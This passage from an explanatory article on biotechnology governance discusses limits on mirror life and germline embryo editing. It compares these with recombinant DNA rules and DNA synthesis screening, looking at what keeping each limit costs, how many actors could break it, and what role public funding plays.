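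In 2025 scientists and policy specialists held conferences on mirror life in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Most of the disagreement has been about how early research toward a mirror organism should stop. A limit on the final step alone would leave very little time to react if somebody ignored it. But a limit on earlier steps would interfere with useful chemistry, and some researchers who make mirror molecules object to that.

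The limit on making mirror organisms seems to be holding, but nobody is yet able to make one. It will become harder to keep if the technical obstacles are overcome or somebody finds a profitable use for the organisms. The scientists' best decision may have been to act before either happened, when they were asking people to give up only an ambition, before anyone had a business to give up.

### Embryo editing

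If a doctor edits the genes of an embryo that becomes a child, the child may pass the changes on to later generations. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to do this until they had settled the safety questions and society broadly supported it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, editing the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV.

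Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against editing embryos for pregnancy had not stopped him, but the reaction probably strengthened it by showing others the likely consequences of breaking it. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he hoped to edit embryos too, he met strong opposition and did not announce any pregnancy.

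Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider applications for trials of the procedure, which effectively blocks them. Congress has to renew this restriction regularly and could drop it in a single budget negotiation.

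In 2025 several start-ups began to challenge the norm openly. Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent inherited disease, and Manhattan Genomics has similar aims. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive promised to publish its findings and not to attempt a pregnancy unless research showed that editing was safe. This commitment is voluntary, and the company would judge the safety evidence itself even though its future depends on the result.

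Commercial incentives could also push embryo-editing companies beyond preventing single-gene diseases. Most couples at risk of passing on such a disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Few families would need editing instead, so a company that wanted a large market would have a reason to offer changes that more parents might want, such as a lower risk of common diseases or greater height.

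The older part of the industry has tried to defend the norm. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy, including a trade association, called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. Their members' treatments make genetic changes that patients do not pass on to their children, so they gave up nothing by supporting the moratorium. They could also suffer if a start-up harmed a child and the public blamed gene editing in general. Established nuclear operators face the same risk from new reactor companies.

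### Why some of the limits held better

| Limit | What it costs to keep | How many could break it | Role of public money | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A delay of months, then slower experiments | Few laboratories at first, many later | Paid for most of the early research | Held, then loosened as evidence came in |
| DNA synthesis screening | Expert time for as long as the company trades | More than 700 suppliers | Supports many of the customers | Common among large suppliers, uneven elsewhere |
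| Mirror life | A distant research goal | Nobody yet | Supported some of the early work | Untested |
| Embryo editing | A possible new market | Many laboratories and clinics | Largely absent in the United States | Broken in 2018, now under commercial pressure |

What each group had to give up explains much of this pattern. Scientists readily accepted a short delay to their work and the loss of a distant goal. DNA suppliers have to pay for screening every day, and they can see rivals saving money by skipping it. Embryo editing companies would have to give up the product they exist to develop. But even an expensive limit can last, since the largest DNA suppliers have kept screening for more than 15 years while prices fell.

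The more people who could break a limit, the more likely it is that someone will. If each of ten laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10 per cent. With 700 laboratories, it is 99.9 per cent. A few companies that refuse to screen DNA can undo much of the benefit of hundreds that do, and one scientist was enough to break the norm on embryo editing. Members of a small group can also watch and persuade one another, as the leading DNA suppliers did in 2009.

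Public funding gave the limits on recombinant DNA much of their force, because the NIH could withdraw a university's grants without a new law. The government has no such leverage over privately funded research. Federal law bars public funding for research that destroys or endangers human embryos, so American embryo editing companies rely on private investors and have no grants to lose. Like the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA, the 2026 policy on DNA screening binds only scientists who receive government funding.

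Four cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since the limits that required little sacrifice have also tended to involve small groups of publicly funded scientists. DNA screening is the most informative exception. The companies involved are private, face many competitors and bear a continuing cost for screening, yet the largest have complied. These large companies are also asking Congress to make screening compulsory, because they doubt that the rest will screen voluntarily.
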